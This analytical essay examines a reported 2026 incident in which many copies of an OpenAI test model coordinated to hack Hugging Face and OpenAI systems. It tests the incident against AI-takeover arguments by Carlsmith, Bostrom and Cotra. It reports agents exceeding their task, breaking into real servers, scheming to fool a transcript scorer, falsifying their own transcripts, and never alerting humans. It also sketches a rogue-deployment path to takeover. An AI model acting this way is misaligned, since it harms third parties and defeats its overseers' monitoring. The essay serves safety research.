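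The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, the records of their actions, and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead they spent days on ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

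This differs from the first explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in their written reasoning in getting information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

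The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about how many used the message board. A simple text search identified those agents, but nobody could read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and did not check its classification of motives in detail. Hjalmar Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators admitting that they might not have noticed if Sol had lied. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry.

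### What the agents did for one another

In his 2022 argument, Karnofsky assumed that AIs would coordinate, and he offered little evidence for this. The July agents did so without instruction from people. One agent with a large budget for its run gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. They developed rules about who could change shared files and who could veto a step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they introduced digital signatures. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents benefiting from the shared work without contributing to it.

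Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results could help everyone else. Recruiters looked for volunteers whose runs were nearly over and pressured those who hesitated. According to the investigators, the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, however long it ran. Testing the capabilities of one copy of a model at a time would not reveal what a group can achieve.

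However, the agents had an unusually good reason to cooperate. They were all trying to get past the same scorer, a general method would help all of them, and they had no prize to divide. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies of an AI can organise themselves when their interests coincide, but it does not show that they would stay united if their interests diverged.

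None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. One would expect this uniformity if copies of the same model tend to make the same choice.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts. One refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through a compromised account. A third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had asked complied. More often, agents continued despite their doubts. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

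Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. But agents on the board were a small minority of those launched, and most had gone looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for instance, only 6% ever used the board. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten copies of these models would attack a company if they got the chance.

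Other tests give some idea of how often agents exceed their instructions. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). At that rate, about 800 of 10,000 similar runs would include at least one such action, though the rate would surely vary with the model and the task. In May, according to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. The count shows that the problem goes beyond one incident, but calculating a rate would require the number of runs.

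### Carlsmith's three properties in the July agents

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI called the attack the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". This makes it the best available case for examining whether any real agents are APS systems in Carlsmith's sense.

Hacking better than the best humans would be enough for advanced capability. The July agents broke into a real company, and on 11 July they went from their first successful exploit to running their own code on its servers in only about eleven hours. But the investigators did not compare this with what an expert human team could have done, and the agents started with working credentials they had found exposed on the internet. The agents came closer to meeting the condition as a group than any one of them did alone, because they chose the target, divided the work and carried out the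 attack by themselves.

The evidence for agentic planning is much stronger. One agent considered tampering with the scoring process at the end of its run, but weighed the expected consequences and dropped the idea. It estimated that tampering would make a difference in less than 5% of cases and might carry more than a 20% risk of failing the task. Some agents passed detailed notes to a successor before their runs ended, which allowed projects to outlast the agents that had begun them. But many agents joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful, and some took up whatever work the others were doing without much thought about whether it would help them.

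Strategic awareness, the ability to plan with an understanding of what power would bring, is the hardest of the three to judge. The July agents did reason this way on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues examined the motives of 100 of them and found that 66 showed a broader interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure. One reasoned that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. Since the agents had different tasks, they were looking for things that would help almost any agent, which is close to Carlsmith's definition of power.

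However, the agents were badly wrong about some things. The strict scorer did not exist, and some agents thought, for reasons the investigators could not determine, that Hugging Face might host the programs they had to break into. These mistakes don't rule out strategic awareness, since people also seek power based on false beliefs. But they are evidence against the agents having understood their position about as well as a human would.

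The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading the people who could have stopped them. They learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small experiments, and the reasoning behind them concerned the scorer. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait.

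The volunteers who risked their own runs do not clearly contradict Bostrom's claim that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. One agent with a large remaining budget worried about giving it up, then decided its prospects were already near zero and called the sacrifice rational. If other copies can carry on the work, a single copy's survival matters little to the shared goal. The group's survival would matter much more, and it is not known whether the agents would have defended it.

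Researchers could help answer this by putting the same model in a similar situation, letting a group of agents discover that people were about to shut all of them down, and seeing whether they resisted. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and closed it to researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The agents planned, and they sought power over computers because it was useful, but it is unknown whether they would have sought power over people for the same reason.

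### The same models as research workers

The investigation itself is evidence of these models' limits, since Sol did much of the work. Its analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. While preparing a chart, one agent missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, although no human could have read so much so quickly.

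The attackers had similar weaknesses. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then went ahead when nobody replied. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work. They also made confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart, which led others to rush their plans.

These are serious weaknesses for an AI that would have to keep a complicated plan secret for months. Other evidence from 2026 is consistent with them. OpenAI's "research intern" still worked under human direction, and no model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's November test. It is hard to measure how quickly the weaknesses are disappearing. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR says its recent time-horizon figures are not robust.

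Unreliable agents can still be dangerous in large numbers. The group lost several members to failed experiments and learned from the results, while a lone attacker might not have survived the first mistake. The group could continue after these losses because failures inside OpenAI's test environment had little consequence and went unnoticed.

### How far the agents were from a strategic advantage

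Nothing known about the incident suggests that the agents had a major strategic advantage, which would require a risk of at least ten million deaths. They read private records at one company and gained control of some of its servers. According to the Indian Express, they also broke into a computer cluster inside OpenAI and obtained keys that exposed some of its internal data to the public internet. This is a serious breach of two important companies, but the standard for a DSA is complete world domination, which would take far more power.

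Testing only whether these agents could defeat humanity would therefore have correctly shown that they could not, but it would have given no warning of their attacks. The agents attacked because it seemed a good way to pass a test. They did not wait until they could win, as Bostrom's AI would, or weigh the odds of a rebellion, as the desperate AIs in Sotala's scenario do.

Luck seems to have helped end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by then or soon afterwards. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the agents but don't know which process. By that time the attack had also produced little of use for fooling the scorer, and the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments seemed to lose interest. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. The same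 day, agents obtained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service, and OpenAI later reported that agents compromised more of its infrastructure in the following days.

OpenAI had received an earlier warning on 4 July, when agents' heavy use of the shared system caused an outage. The company paused some tests, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages on the board agents were using at the time. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages for one another again. Carlsmith had predicted that developers might respond to warnings by fixing a particular symptom and leaving the cause in place, and something like that happened here.

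A heading in OpenAI's technical report on the incident claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected it as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, but thought it likely that the filters for cyberattacks would have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI had switched those filters off because they would have prevented it from measuring how well the models could hack. Capability tests can thus give an AI an opportunity it otherwise lacks, because they combine a difficult goal, weaker safeguards and many copies of a model with days to work. Developers need to contain such tests more strictly than ordinary use, because an agent being tested for a dangerous ability can do real harm if it can reach the outside world.

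Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, whose computing estimates Karnofsky had used, drew a more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compared the incident with cases from six months earlier, in which single agents had altered tests or looked up answers. By that comparison, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant the distance in tendencies such as cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She was not estimating the probability of takeover or claiming that the agents had half of a DSA.

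She thought the next step would be a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents secretly keeps running inside an AI company. Leading agents, she thought, would probably be capable of this within six months. The group could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models as they appeared, and eventually control its AI development. If governments and armies depended on the company's AI by then, the group could take power from them too. It could start without a strategic advantage, because the company would keep supplying better models and more computers.

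One commenter listed ways of taking over, including advanced nanotechnology, robots, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, and objected that most would not be available within six months. That would be a good objection to a forecast of takeover in six months, but Cotra's forecast covers only the first step. Her argument is weaker where she claims that the July agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. The agents made no serious attempt to do so, so the incident doesn't show whether they could have succeeded.

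Her forecast will also be hard to check. If a developer found a rogue deployment by February 2027, the discovery would confirm that agents had become capable of establishing one. If nobody found one, it might be because agents were still incapable of it, were capable but had no reason to try, or had established one and hidden it.
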